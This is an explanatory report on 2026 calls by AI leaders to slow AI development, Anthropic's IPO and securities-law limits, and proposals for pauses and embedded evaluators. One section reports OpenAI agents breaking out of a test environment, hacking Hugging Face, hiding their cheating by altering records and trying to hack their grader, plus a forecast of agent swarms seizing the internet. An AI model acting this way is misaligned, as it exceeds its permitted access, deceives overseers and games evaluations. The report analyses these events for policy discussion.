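# AI leaders' calls to slow AI development and Anthropic's 2026 stock market listing

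## Which companies are involved, and how does a listing work?

In 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX said publicly that AI development should slow down. All three head companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. SpaceX had bought Musk's AI company, xAI, in February. SpaceX and then Anthropic also held an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public, in 2026. Each IPO was the largest on record at the time. OpenAI was preparing its own IPO.

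The timing strengthened an old suspicion that AI companies' warnings serve as promotion, because calling a product dangerously powerful also tells investors that it is powerful. Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's warnings and its support for regulation had drawn accusations of hype and of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to its own advantage. Judging these accusations takes some knowledge of the companies and of US securities law, which requires a company selling shares to publish certain warnings and discourages its executives from saying much else.

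### The three companies

Anthropic, based in San Francisco, sells access to its Claude models to businesses and individual subscribers. Anthropic says on its investor website that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. Until November, private investors, founders and staff owned the company. A funding round in May valued it at $965 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

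Dario Amodei also writes long essays about AI. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) covered his January essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT and is led by Sam Altman, remains private. InvestmentNews, a trade publication for financial advisers, reported during the year that OpenAI had filed to register an IPO. But in September Altman told *Fortune* that going public now would be "ill-advised", which put off a listing until at least 2027 (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*).

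SpaceX launches rockets and sells satellite internet access through Starlink. Its AI business came from xAI, a separate company Musk had built, which made the chatbot Grok and owned the social network X. SpaceX, already planning its own listing, bought xAI on 2 February, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*. Musk was chief executive of both companies. Scientific American gave the combined company's reported value as $1.25 trillion. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI as having billions of dollars in debt and scant revenue, with much of that revenue coming from Musk's other businesses.

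In May Musk said that xAI would stop being a separate company and that its products would carry the name SpaceXAI. xAI's account on X took that name on 6 July, according to Pulse 2.0. "xAI" is still the handier label for the AI side of SpaceX. The May announcement came with a deal that let Anthropic use Colossus 1, one of SpaceX's supercomputers, according to Tesla North's *Elon Musk Merges xAI Into SpaceX to Create New 'SpaceXAI' Brand* (2026). So Musk's company both competes with Anthropic and supplies it. SpaceX shares began trading on 12 June, after a sale that raised about $75 billion (Ruwitch, *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever*, 2026).

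### What a public benefit corporation owes

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations. In an ordinary company, the directors answer to the shareholders' financial interest. By contrast, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says on its cover that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and against the purpose in its charter, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

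The word "balance" does not put safety ahead of profit, and the board decides how much weight to give each consideration. Experts told the Associated Press that this leaves the company wide leeway, including over how to measure whether it benefits society (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, ABC News, 2026). Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain what public benefit status changes. Musk bid so far above what advisers thought Twitter was worth that its directors would have breached their duty by refusing, whatever they thought of him as an owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. The status therefore does more to allow a board to turn down money than to help anyone force it to.

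Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters through a single special share. People who buy the listed shares get one vote per share but cannot outvote the founders, even if they all agree. Because shareholders have no realistic way to replace the management, any stock market pressure on Anthropic to move faster would have to come through the share price and the company's need for capital.

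### From confidential filing to first trade

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must first register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. Anthropic's registration lasted from 1 June to 18 November.

Anthropic's listing began with a confidential filing, a draft registration that the SEC reviews before the public sees it. This lets a company answer the regulator's questions, and even drop the plan, without showing its accounts to competitors. Anthropic announced the filing in a few sentences, saying that it had not set the number of shares or the price and that the draft gave it "the option to go public". The notice was short because the SEC rule for such notices allows only basic facts about a planned offering.

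The public prospectus followed on 26 October. It is called an S-1, after the form it uses, and describes the company's business, finances and risks. The first public version left the price and number of shares blank. Companies amend the prospectus as they proceed, and by 3 November Anthropic had added its third-quarter results and new text on AI safety, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

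The SEC checks that a company has disclosed what the rules require, and leaves investors to decide whether the shares are worth buying. The cover page of Anthropic's prospectus carries a notice that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the shares, nor judged whether the prospectus is accurate, and that saying otherwise is a crime. ICR, a communications firm that advises companies on listings, is therefore wrong to write that the SEC "reviews and approves" the prospectus.

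The next step is the roadshow, a round of presentations to investors. Anthropic opened its roadshow on 10 November, fifteen days after the public filing, and posted a video of it online. On the same day, Anthropic (2026) published a provisional price range of $70 to $78 a share for 825 million shares. The underwriters are the banks that manage the sale, led here by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. They ask investors how many shares they would buy at various prices, and the company adjusts the range in response. Nobody may complete a sale at this stage.

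Strong demand led Anthropic to change both the price and the number of shares. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) set the final price at $83 and raised the number of shares to 980 million, a sale worth $81.3 billion. The company itself sold all of the additional 155 million shares, and existing holders sold the roughly 24 million they had planned to sell. The SEC declared the registration effective the same day, which made the sale lawful.

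Trading began the next morning on the Nasdaq under the symbol ANT. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported that the company had set aside up to 20% of the offering for retail investors, who are members of the public rather than funds. Once trading starts, investors buy shares from one another, so a first-day price rise benefits those who received shares at the offer price. It brings the company nothing directly, though it makes any later share sale more lucrative. Anthropic's proceeds depended on opinion of the company up to the evening of 18 November, so only statements made before then could have affected them.

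### Why the law demands warnings and discourages talk

Because the regulator does not vouch for the shares, US law protects buyers mainly through disclosure. ICR says the aim is to put everything a potential investor would want to know in one place, the prospectus. This includes risk factors, which are passages warning investors about things that could harm the company. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports more than 90 pages of them in Anthropic's registration statement.

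The risk factors section of a prospectus is long largely because of liability. Investors who lose money can sue if the company misstated or left out a material fact, and a published warning is one of the company's best defences. The company therefore has good reason to list every danger its officers can think of. This makes the presence of a risk factor weak evidence that the company is boasting, and fairly weak evidence that its leaders worry about the danger. The specific wording, and whether it matches what the same people say elsewhere, is better evidence on both points.

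The same logic restricts speech outside the prospectus. Free Writings' *IPOs, Follow-On Offerings, Road Shows, and Earnings Guidance* (2018) explains that the SEC's rules aim to stop a company from improperly "conditioning the market", which means stirring up appetite for the shares by other routes than the prospectus. Lawyers call a breach "gun jumping". The rules divide the process into three phases:

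- Before the company files its registration statement, it may not offer the shares to the public at all.
- Between filing and the day the registration takes effect, it may make offers, but any written offer has to follow the rules for a prospectus, and it may not complete a sale.
- Once the registration is effective, it may sell, though limits on publicity continue for a while.

Law firms advise clients to be more careful than that outline suggests. Gibson Dunn's *Communications during the IPO Process* (2025) advises caution from the hiring of underwriters at the latest. It tells executives to avoid any public mention of a possible IPO even earlier, because a mention forfeits most of the exemptions that protect ordinary company statements. The firm says this "quiet period" ends 25 days after the offering. If a company breaks the rules, the SEC can impose a "cooling-off" delay, perhaps at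 a bad moment in the market, and buyers may gain the right to return their shares for a refund, according to Securities Lawyer 101 (2026). Even permitted conversations with investors carry liability for misstatements, so Ropes & Gray's *Communications During an IPO* recommends keeping them consistent with the registration statement. The rules can also apply to internal messages. ICR says the SEC sanctioned the discount site Groupon in 2011 after its chief executive, Andrew Mason, defended the company's finances in a memo to staff.

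These limits affected the three men differently. SpaceX's quiet period ended in early July, so Musk could speak fairly freely by September. Altman discussed a listing, which the guides warn against, but only to play it down. Amodei was restricted throughout. The June draft was submitted confidentially and did not count as the public filing, so the September essay appeared in the first and strictest phase. A second essay, on 30 November, appeared within the 25-day period after the sale.

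An essay about AI policy is not on its face an offer of shares, and the rules do not require silence on every subject. But if danger sells shares, as critics charge, then publishing an essay about danger two months before an IPO looks a lot like conditioning the market. Amodei's silence on how the listing fitted with the slowdown is poor evidence of evasion, because a lawyer would have advised it under these restrictions.

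### Pacing, a pause and a stop

"Slow down" can mean several things, and press coverage often failed to distinguish them. For example, Randall's article ran under a line about Anthropic's "calls for AI development pause", although Amodei had asked for something milder than a pause.

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities. In the September essay, Amodei wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align their models (make the models' aims and behaviour match what people intend) and to build safeguards. Outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Amodei expected that progress would still seem fast.

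A pause is a temporary halt to training or releasing more capable models, while a stop has no planned resumption. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for a pause on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland would halt AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement with China. Work would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as the competition allowed. In the November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected both a stop and a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

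A halt in training is easier for outsiders to check than a slower pace. Anyone with access to a company's computers can tell whether training has stopped, but unless someone sets a rate in advance, a company can describe almost any speed as slower than it might have been.

The effect of a slowdown also depends on which stage of development slows. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns from vast amounts of data, mostly by predicting the next piece of text. A company can slow this stage by starting later or using less computing power. In later training, developers refine the model with examples of good answers and practice tasks that reward success. The model gains much of its skill at long tasks during this stage, and much of the alignment work happens here too, so spending more time on it could make a model safer or simply more capable. The last stage is release, when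 customers get access, and a company can delay it to run more tests on the finished model.

Delaying release is the easiest of these to announce, but it does the least to address one of Amodei's main worries, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. The company may still use an unreleased model internally to write code and run experiments.

### Main events of 2026

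| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | Amodei publishes "The Adolescence of Technology" | Kahn |
| 2 February | SpaceX buys xAI | Gerut |
| May | A private funding round values Anthropic at $965 billion | Inquisitr |
| 6 May | Musk says SpaceX will absorb xAI; Anthropic gains use of Colossus 1 | Tesla North |
| June | Amodei publishes "Policy on the AI Exponential" | Amodei |
| 1 June | Anthropic confidentially submits a draft registration | Anthropic |
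| 12 June | SpaceX shares begin trading | Ruwitch |
| 6 July | xAI's account on X takes the name SpaceXAI | Pulse 2.0 |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Randall |
| 12 September | *Fortune* publishes Altman's remark that an IPO now would be "ill-advised" | Randall |
| By 14 September | Musk publicly backs Amodei's proposal | Randall |
| 14 September | AI-related shares fall worldwide | Randall |
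| 26 October | Anthropic files its public prospectus | Anthropic |
| By 3 November | Anthropic amends the prospectus with third-quarter results | Rijo |
| 10 November | Anthropic opens its roadshow with a range of $70 to $78 a share | Anthropic |
| 18 November | Anthropic sets the price at $83; the SEC declares the registration effective | Anthropic |
| 19 November | Anthropic shares begin trading on Nasdaq | Revell |
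| 30 November | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" | Lifland |
| 1 December | The AI Futures Project replies with a call for a pause | Lifland |

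## What was said about slowing down before September 2026?

In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, but Amodei and Altman did not. By the end of July 2026, Amodei had signed a staff letter asking for the means to slow development, and Altman had discussed slowing down with the White House. Musk's company was absent from the staff letter.

### The 2023 pause letter

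The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted developers to stop work for six months on anything more advanced than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Kahn (2023) reported on the letter the day it became news, in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Musk was the only leader of an AI company to sign, according to the reference page *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. All the major company leaders supported the Statement on AI Risk later that year, which stressed the danger to humanity's survival but included no call for restrictions.

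Three months after the letter, Musk said he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to a pause but had wanted his view on record (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). Some of the letter's critics took AI risk seriously. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to warn about the technology, thought the research would happen in China instead. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called pausing a collective action problem.

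No pause followed. By July 2023 Musk was presenting a new company, xAI, as "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, according to McBride and Metz (2023), in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*. Fortune (2023) recalled that the letter Musk had signed that spring said such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". His warning may still have been sincere, even though he started a competitor four months after asking competitors to stop. He may have decided that if he could not stop the race he had better be in it. But signing the letter required no sacrifice from him, and it gave his rivals no reason to think he would hold back if they did.

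In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the time well. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception, so studying them for alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

### January 2026: a slowdown is "untenable"

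On 26 January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "stopping or even substantially slowing" AI was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company declines to build it, others will build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, he wrote, authoritarian countries would continue. The technology is worth so much to them, economically and militarily, that he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop without a way to enforce the deal.

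He did allow for "a slight moderation", though most of the slowing in his plan would happen in countries such as China. Democracies would deny autocracies advanced chips and the equipment for making them, which might hold those countries back for a few years. Democracies could use some of that lead to build AI more carefully, while still moving fast enough to stay comfortably ahead. Industry standards and regulation would manage the race between companies in democracies.

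Axios' *Behind the Curtain* presented Amodei's 38-page essay as a warning of civilisation-level damage. Amodei wrote that Claude was already speeding up the development of its successors, and that AI might build the next generation by itself within one or two years. He also listed AI companies among the risks. But he asked only for limited rules, because stronger ones would need better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" than anyone then had. He thought there was a decent chance that such evidence would come, so his later change of mind is less of a reversal than it looks, although he did not say what evidence would be enough.

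People had told Amodei that Anthropic's public disagreements with government AI policy would hurt the company. He replied that its valuation had risen more than sixfold in the year it had been speaking up. He meant that a company can be candid without hurting its business, but a critic could take the same figure as a sign that candour is good for business, which would fit the suspicion that the warnings are salesmanship. The figure is weak support for either reading, since AI companies' revenues were also growing quickly and the disagreements were about regulation and chip exports.

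In New Delhi in February, Altman said that the world was not prepared and that the pace of AI development was "stressful and anxiety-inducing", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026).

### June: an option to pause

On 4 June, three days after its confidential filing, Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that it would expect to join a coordinated slowdown if others could be shown to be slowing too. Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote the piece for the Anthropic Institute, the company's in-house research group, and used internal data to argue that recursive self-improvement could arrive sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

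They reported that in May Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. They also described a test in which Anthropic asks each new model to make a small AI training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

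The researchers also tested models' judgement. They took 129 moments when a member of staff had led a research session off course, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's choice 64% of the time. On 127 other occasions, when the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Favaro and Clark, who published both results, also called the eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, and wrote that Claude still lagged well behind people at choosing goals.

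From this they concluded that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Anthropic's own participation depended on two conditions:

- Systems would have to exist that let frontier developers verify that others around the world had really stopped or slowed, and that stopped a bad actor from using the slowdown to jump ahead in secret.
- Other developers at or near the frontier would have to slow or pause as well, in a way that could be verified.

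If both conditions held, the company expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause", but it did not promise to. The verification systems did not exist. Favaro and Clark noted that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that earlier arms control regimes took decades to build. A pause would also need an agreed trigger, an agreed way to end it and someone to settle disputes. The Council on Foreign Relations described the proposal as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

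Anthropic had asked for the ability to pause but had not yet asked anyone to pause. Some coverage made its statement sound stronger, including Fortune (2026), which wrote that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause" just as it prepared to go public.

In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said he did not think Anthropic's warning was "a genuine call to slow down". He said Amodei's essays suggested that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Giansiracusa also thought a pause was impossible, and not only because of China: "Elon Musk would never slow down." He thought the coding figures showed that AI was helpful but did not amount to "a great leap". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train"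 about recursive self-improvement. The magazine noted that the warning came days after the confidential filing. Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions about how the brake would work, or about the criticism that the company overstates what its systems can do.

Giansiracusa's doubt about sincerity had some basis, since Amodei had called a substantial slowdown untenable only four months earlier. If a pause is impossible, Anthropic gave up nothing by offering to join one, so the offer is poor evidence of its intentions. Giansiracusa had also said that progress might or might not speed up, and that doubt has held up less well. By September, Amodei was writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it.

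### June: tests before release

In "Policy on the AI Exponential", published on 10 June, Amodei wrote that transparency laws were no longer enough. Until then Anthropic had mostly supported such laws, including SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei's main evidence was Mythos Preview, whose ability to find security flaws had shown that frontier models could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security.

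Amodei based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. A qualified third party would have to test any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government licensed and inspected. They would look at four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Amodei wanted to limit the blocking power to these four risks to guard against political favouritism. Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay and said it would put substantial money behind it.

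These rules were much tougher than what Amodei had asked for in January, but they applied to the release of models. A company could still train models as fast as it liked and use them internally, subject to security standards. Amodei wrote that stronger measures might become necessary, "perhaps relatively soon", if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but he did not want to adopt them prematurely.

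### July: the staff letter

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI was giving them. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier".

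The signatories warned of a real risk that AI capabilities would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down then. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

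The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the public list, shows 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The total had reached 1,324 by the time Willison, a software developer and blogger, described the letter.

Support for the open letter varied by company. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, passed on a calculation based on LinkedIn staff numbers. It showed that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Mowshowitz said SpaceX was the only company "conspicuously missing". Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter.

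Critics on both sides attacked the letter. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, called it "softpedaling". He thought opening with AI's benefits made a potential catastrophe sound like a good thing that needed a little extra care. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collected complaints from the other side. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said the companies "could just stop". Others suspected established companies of trying to shut out newcomers.

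The charge of regulatory capture is weaker against this letter than against the June proposal, because the signatories proposed no licence, test or fee that a smaller company would struggle to afford. A future pacing agreement could still favour the companies already leading, depending on its terms. The letter also seems unlikely to have been meant as publicity for the signatories' employers, since 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names.

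In a podcast interview released the weekend before the letter, Altman said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", meaning the point at which AI surpasses humans. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Altman expected the result to be "hugely positive". Musk also wrote on X, "We are in the Singularity."

The day after the letter appeared, Altman told reporters at the US Capitol that he had discussed with White House officials "the need to pace it as the models get more capable". He said OpenAI had helped with the letter's wording. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that he said on another podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could "harden" against new capabilities. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had affected him "viscerally" and had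 forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

His two positions are compatible, because someone can expect AI to turn out very well and still want more time to prepare for it. But the phrase "may have to" left the decision for later. OpenAI was just as cautious when it endorsed the letter, placing the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

### What was new in September

Much of "We Must Pace the Frontier" had been said before. In January, Amodei had warned about AI building AI, and in June the Anthropic Institute had set out the case for an internationally verified slowdown. The word "pacing" came from the July letter, which Amodei linked to. He had also proposed outside testing before, though mainly as a condition of release.

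The largest change was that Amodei wanted the slowdown to begin. In June and July, Anthropic and the letter's signatories had asked for the ability to slow down later, but in September he wrote that "we must slow the pace". He thought the 2023 campaigners could not say what to do with the extra time. His own answer was that researchers could now learn a great deal from current models about how alignment goes wrong, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

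His proposal for embedded evaluators was also new. These outside assessors would have employee-like access to a company's models and safety work, and would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) led with that commitment.

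In September, Amodei also called for more coordination than he had in January, when he had suggested standards and regulation for companies in democracies. He now wanted those companies to agree on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress" as well. He also wanted democracies to try to coordinate as far as possible with authoritarian governments, which he had previously seen no way to persuade to stop. Anthropic's unilateral commitment covered only the evaluators, while the limits on speed still depended on agreement with other companies. Amodei thought some forms of that coordination would need government support to be legal.

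## What did Amodei ask for in September, and why then?

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed embedded evaluators, agreed limits on speed and international coordination. Earlier that week, one of Anthropic's researchers had quit in protest, and the company's head of alignment science had put the chance of an AI-caused mass extinction above 10%.

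### The week before the essay

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the industry was gambling with people's lives, Zhang (张) reported for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn in *死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Dario Amodei“全球放缓AI”呼吁*. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) quotes Coxon as saying that AI developers themselves "earnestly believe" the technology could kill everyone before the decade is out. The posts spread widely, and Amodei's essay followed four days later (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*).

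Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then replied that Coxon was correct. Reports disagree about the period Hubinger's own estimate covers. Zhang reported a chance of more than 10% within this decade, which leaves about four years, while Trent reported more than 10% within ten years, which extends to 2036. Both versions are a personal judgement, but Hubinger is in charge of the relevant research and had far more to lose by saying it than an outside critic would.

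Officials in Washington were unmoved. Trump told reporters he had no concern at all about AI causing human extinction, Zhang reported. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and technology adviser, said on Fox News that Coxon's statement was meant to scare the public and push lawmakers into heavy regulation. Stuart Russell, who teaches AI at Berkeley, said the laboratories were warning that they would probably kill everyone and asking governments to stop them, while governments were responding with offers of tax cuts and data centres.

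Amodei wrote that two developments had convinced him over the previous few months: a jump in the speed of AI progress since about the start of summer, and the Hugging Face break-in. Coxon's resignation was not one of them, though the essay can be read as an answer to Coxon. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, introduced it by recalling the week's warnings from Anthropic's staff.

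A reference to Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, suggests that Amodei was at least revising the text in the last few days. Amodei wrote that he agreed with Bessent about the danger of a Chinese lead in AI. Bessent had told a Breitbart event that if China pulled away on AI "then nothing else would matter", and ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026) reported the remark on 9 September. The timing is equally consistent with an essay written in response to Coxon and with one already under way that Amodei hurried out or updated.

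The share sale was also close when Amodei called for a slowdown. According to Zhang, Anthropic had planned to file its public prospectus, which would open its accounts to the public, as early as the week before the essay, but had not yet done so. If Amodei meant the essay to drum up interest in the shares, the timing was legally awkward.

### Why he wanted to slow down

Amodei began with the benefits that a slowdown would delay. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. By his reasoning, people would die because of a delay, so the safety work done in the extra time has to outweigh those deaths.

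Anthropic had previously tried to manage the danger by investing in risk prevention while it built more capable models. Amodei now thought this was not enough, because prevention could not keep up with improving capabilities. More money for safety research would not solve the problem if each new generation of models arrived before researchers had understood the last one.

Amodei blamed the acceleration mainly on recursive self-improvement, which he said was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. The worry is a feedback loop in which each model does more of the work of building its successor, so new models arrive sooner and people have less time to check each one. He wrote that this should proceed "very carefully, if at all". The "if at all" is surprising because Anthropic had said in June that its own model was writing most of its code. He also told CBS News, in *Anthropic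 CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning*, that the growth was a sign that "we need to slow down".

The same loop could also speed up safety research, since an AI that can do the work of a machine learning engineer can presumably do some of the work of an alignment researcher. AI companies plan to use it this way, but Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, called the plans "nebulous" and did not think they would deliver well-understood alignment within a year or two. The main question is whether people can trust the results. Coding tasks usually come with a pass-or-fail test, whereas judging whether an AI system is safe may depend on the honesty of the AI systems doing the research. Amodei's argument holds only if alignment research speeds up less than capabilities research. That seems likely, though he was describing a trend that had begun only a few months earlier.

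### The Hugging Face incident and the forecast

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were working as agents. An agent is a running copy of a model that can take actions by itself, and a company can run many copies of one model at once. More than 1,200 agents took part, according to Zhang. They divided up the work by leaving one another messages, altered records to hide their cheating, and in some cases carried on after recognising that their actions were unethical.

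Amodei stressed that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, that some sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed, and that they tried to hack the "grader", the system that scored their performance. He called them a "fanatically devoted collective", linking to an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. The phrase describes how the agents acted, and his argument doesn't depend on whether they felt anything.

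Amodei acknowledged that the incident was easy to dismiss because it caused little damage, hurt nobody, and happened to a competitor. But he said that similar, less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it. According to Zhang, *The Wall Street Journal* had also traced an earlier security incident, in May, to OpenAI agents.

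Amodei worried that in six to twelve months, a swarm of agents like this one might be able to seize control of "the entire internet" through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that is hard to shut down. Counting from the day he published, that would be between March and September 2027. He thought such a takeover might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the possible damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

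Amodei was forecasting what a swarm might be capable of if it were as badly misaligned as the one in July. News reports tended to shorten this. Zhang, for example, reported that Amodei had warned that a rogue group of AI systems could take over the internet within six to twelve months, which sounds like a prediction of an event. Because his forecast was about capability, the absence of a takeover by September 2027 will not refute it. A fairer check would be whether security researchers by then think the best available agents could carry one out.

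The forecast will come true only if alignment stays roughly where it was while capabilities rise, and that condition matters more than the dates. Faster hacking skills are a plausible extrapolation, but OpenAI had every reason to correct the behaviour that caused the incident, and its rivals had been warned. Defenders will also have better AI, and in his November essay Amodei counted well-directed AI systems among the likely best defences against careless or malicious ones. His whole proposal was designed to prevent alignment from falling behind capabilities, so the forecast is best read as a description of what happens if nobody does anything.

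### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators was the only one of the three that Anthropic could carry out by itself. Teams from organisations such as METR would check that each company was following its safety practices and keeping its commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models were aligned. Amodei called on governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment. Altman said OpenAI would match it.

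Evaluators would work inside the company because outsiders see only what it shows them. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages of reports on its models and their risks, but Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlighted Amodei's concession that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Evaluators with free access to the company would make selective reporting harder. They would also be needed to verify any later agreement on the speed of development, since a company cannot easily prove to its competitors that it has slowed down without revealing its methods.

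Testing a finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) pointed out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model can do harm inside the company long before any customer uses it, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Safety also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors every place where a model is running, and testing the model alone doesn't check those. Apollo's business is testing AI systems, and it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had a commercial interest in the conclusion, but its reasoning is sound.

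Even so, the Hugging Face case is weaker evidence for embedded evaluators than it seems, because OpenAI's own employees already had the access such evaluators would get and did not prevent the break-in. An outside team might do no better at spotting trouble in advance, but it would be independent and could report what it finds without worrying about the company's launch dates.

Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf, who has spent years critiquing technology executives' manifestos, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But in a companion newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argued that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose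 serious penalties. METR cannot fine Anthropic or order it to stop a training run. Amodei's request that governments make evaluators compulsory partly addresses this objection, but a law requiring companies to admit evaluators would not by itself require companies to obey them.

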